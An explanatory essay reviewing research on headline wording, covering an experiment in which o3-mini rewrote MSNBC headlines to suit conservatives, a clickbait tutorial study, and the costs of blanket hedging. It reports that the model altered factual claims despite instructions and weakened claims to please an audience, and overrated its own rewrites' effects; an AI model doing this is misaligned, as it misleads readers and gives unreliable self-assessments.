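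### Headlines rewritten by a model

*Can AI Debias the News?* used o3-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, to rewrite ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster, to make them more acceptable to conservatives. In the first experiment, the model could only swap emotive words for milder ones, so an "attack on the Civil Rights Act" became a "criticism" of it. In the second, it could rephrase the whole headline, so a law described as a "license to discriminate" became one "viewed as permitting discrimination".

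The researchers showed the headlines to 176 conservatives in each experiment, and to 172 liberals in the second. They also had o3-mini answer the same questions while imitating the participants, to test whether it could predict how well its rewrites would work. The table shows how much rewriting changed conservatives' answers on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Real readers, word swaps | Simulated readers, word swaps | Real readers, rephrasing | Simulated readers, rephrasing |
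|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to its perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |

Five other OpenAI models also predicted clear effects from the word swaps, though none of the changes among real readers was significant. For rephrased headlines, o3-mini predicted the direction of the effects correctly and came close on trust, but it overestimated the effects on perceived bias and completeness by a factor of about 2.5. Among real readers, liberals trusted the rephrased headlines slightly more than the originals, although three of the other models predicted that liberals would react badly. A newsroom that let a model evaluate its own rewrites could easily adopt a change that readers don't notice.

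Higher trust also doesn't mean that readers were better informed. The researchers had told the model to keep every fact, but other conservatives who compared the two versions reported a changed factual claim in 24% of judgements after word swaps and 38% after rephrasing. Some raters may have counted a change of tone as a change of fact. Still, "viewed as permitting" is a weaker claim than the original, and the model weakened it to suit an audience, without using any evidence about what the policy would do. A tool that did this to science headlines would hedge the findings readers dislike.

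Rewriting can also make tentative claims sound more certain, as the title of *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) suggests. The paper examines this problem in tasks such as simplifying sentences from medical reports and summarising academic abstracts.

### Teaching readers to spot clickbait

Readers could learn to distrust headlines if publishers won't change them. In *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, Wasike (2026) tested a short written tutorial on 858 American social media users. Participants first judged whether each of ten headlines was clickbait and rated how likely they were to click on it, read the story and share it. A randomly chosen group then read the tutorial, while the others read one about the opening lines of news stories. Finally, everyone judged ten new headlines.

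| Average score | Clickbait tutorial, before and after | Other tutorial, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines classified correctly, out of ten | 5.64 → 5.90 | 5.68 → 5.84 |
| Clickbait headlines recognised | 3.10 → 3.36 | 3.22 → 3.30 |
| Willingness to click, read and share (1 to 5) | 2.99 → 2.85 | 2.83 → 2.79 |

The tutorial made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it improved recognition of clickbait by about 0.2 headlines more than the other tutorial did. Willingness to engage fell by 0.1 points more in the trained group, though that group was more willing to begin with and remained slightly more willing at the end. Participants also answered the engagement questions about ordinary headlines, so some of the fall may have been lost interest in real news. Wasike suggests that one session wasn't enough and that training should be repeated.

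The tutorial taught people to look for tricks such as emotional words and references like "he" or "this" that hide what the story is about, but it didn't cover causal claims. The causal headline "Daily coffee reduces the risk of depression" names its subject, uses calm wording and states the finding, so a reader who had learned the lesson perfectly would have no reason to object. That reader might even prefer it to "This morning drink could change your mood", a worse headline that makes a weaker causal claim.

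A tutorial about causal verbs would have to teach a harder skill, because readers can see from a headline that a name is missing but can't see how the study was designed. Adams and colleagues cite research in which even college students who had taken courses in research design found such distinctions difficult.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Where it acts | What researchers measured | Effect | Likely cost | Possible side effect |
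|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest wording that fits the evidence (Adams and colleagues) | Before publication | News headlines aligned with the evidence | 52% to 56% | Expert time for each release | Strong wording for a weak experiment |
| Rewrite in associational wording (Isch's team) | Before publication | Agreement that the study gave causal evidence | 0.3 lower | An edit to each text | Understates good trials if applied to everything |
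| Have a model rephrase the headline (*Can AI Debias the News?*) | Before publication | Conservatives' trust, on a seven-point scale | 0.4 higher | Under a cent, plus checking | Changed facts |
| Add a note on study design (Isch's team) | Beside the text | Agreement that the study gave causal evidence | 0.4 lower | A sentence or two | Readers go on repeating the causal verb |
| Add a caveat (Bott and colleagues) | Beside the text | How confident the researchers seem, out of 100 | 14 to 19 lower | A sentence or two | Lowers confidence even when it makes no sense |
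| Clickbait tutorial (Wasike) | In the reader | Willingness to click, read and share, on a five-point scale | 0.1 lower | Several minutes per reader | Less interest in ordinary news |

The costs are mostly estimates, because these experiments weren't designed to measure them, but the model's fee can be calculated from quoted prices. With o3-mini, a rewrite that used 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 1,000 of output would cost about half a cent. Paying an editor to check the result would cost far more.

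Reach is a better basis for ranking the options than effect size, since a caveat that makes researchers seem 19 points less confident may not change what a reader believes about coffee. New wording in the headline reaches everyone who scrolls past it. A caveat in the article reaches only those who open it and read far enough, and a tutorial reaches only those who take it. Corrections also miss many of the people who saw the headline.

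That favours fixing the headline before publication and adding a note in the article for those who click. But Stovitz and colleagues found that many readers saw little difference between "increased with" and "affects". A better verb would do little for these readers, and the note may be the only part that helps them.

### When caution misinforms

Making a model hedge everything is the simplest way to stop it from overstating causation, but it would also mislead readers about well-supported findings, such as a vaccine's success in a large randomised trial. Bott and colleagues point to coverage of climate change, where critics have accused the media of exaggerating uncertainty and disagreement among scientists.

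Blanket caution in headlines is as uninformative about the quality of the evidence as blanket overstatement. Suppose a news feed carries 100 health headlines, 30 about good trials and 70 about observational studies. If "reduces" is used only for trials and "linked to" only for observational studies, readers can tell the two apart. If every headline says "linked to", readers can only guess that any given one has a 30% chance of resting on a trial, and their guess would be the same if every headline said "reduces".

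Adams and colleagues reply that the strength of the wording should match the strength of the evidence. They propose cautious wording for most correlational findings and strong wording for most experimental ones, with exceptions when the total weight of evidence is unusually high or low, as with "Smoking causes lung cancer" or a surprising result from one tiny trial. They argue that if writers kept to this, even readers who knew nothing about study design would learn something from the difference between "may reduce" and "reduces".

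The exceptions are difficult to apply because someone has to judge the weight of evidence, and automated checks are weakest at that. The trial used only the simple version of the rule, which counted strong wording for a small, poor experiment as a success. Journalists may not correct a bad judgement. Their wording followed the press release in much the same way for both kinds of study, and Adams and colleagues infer that they were responding to how confident the release sounded rather than to the study's methods.

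When the evidence is hard to grade, the publisher has to consider whether overstating or understating it would do more harm. Someone who takes up coffee because of an overstated headline has probably lost very little, but someone who skips an effective vaccine because the headline sounded doubtful could become seriously ill. Overstatement would be the more dangerous error in a headline about an untested supplement that people might take in place of their medicine.
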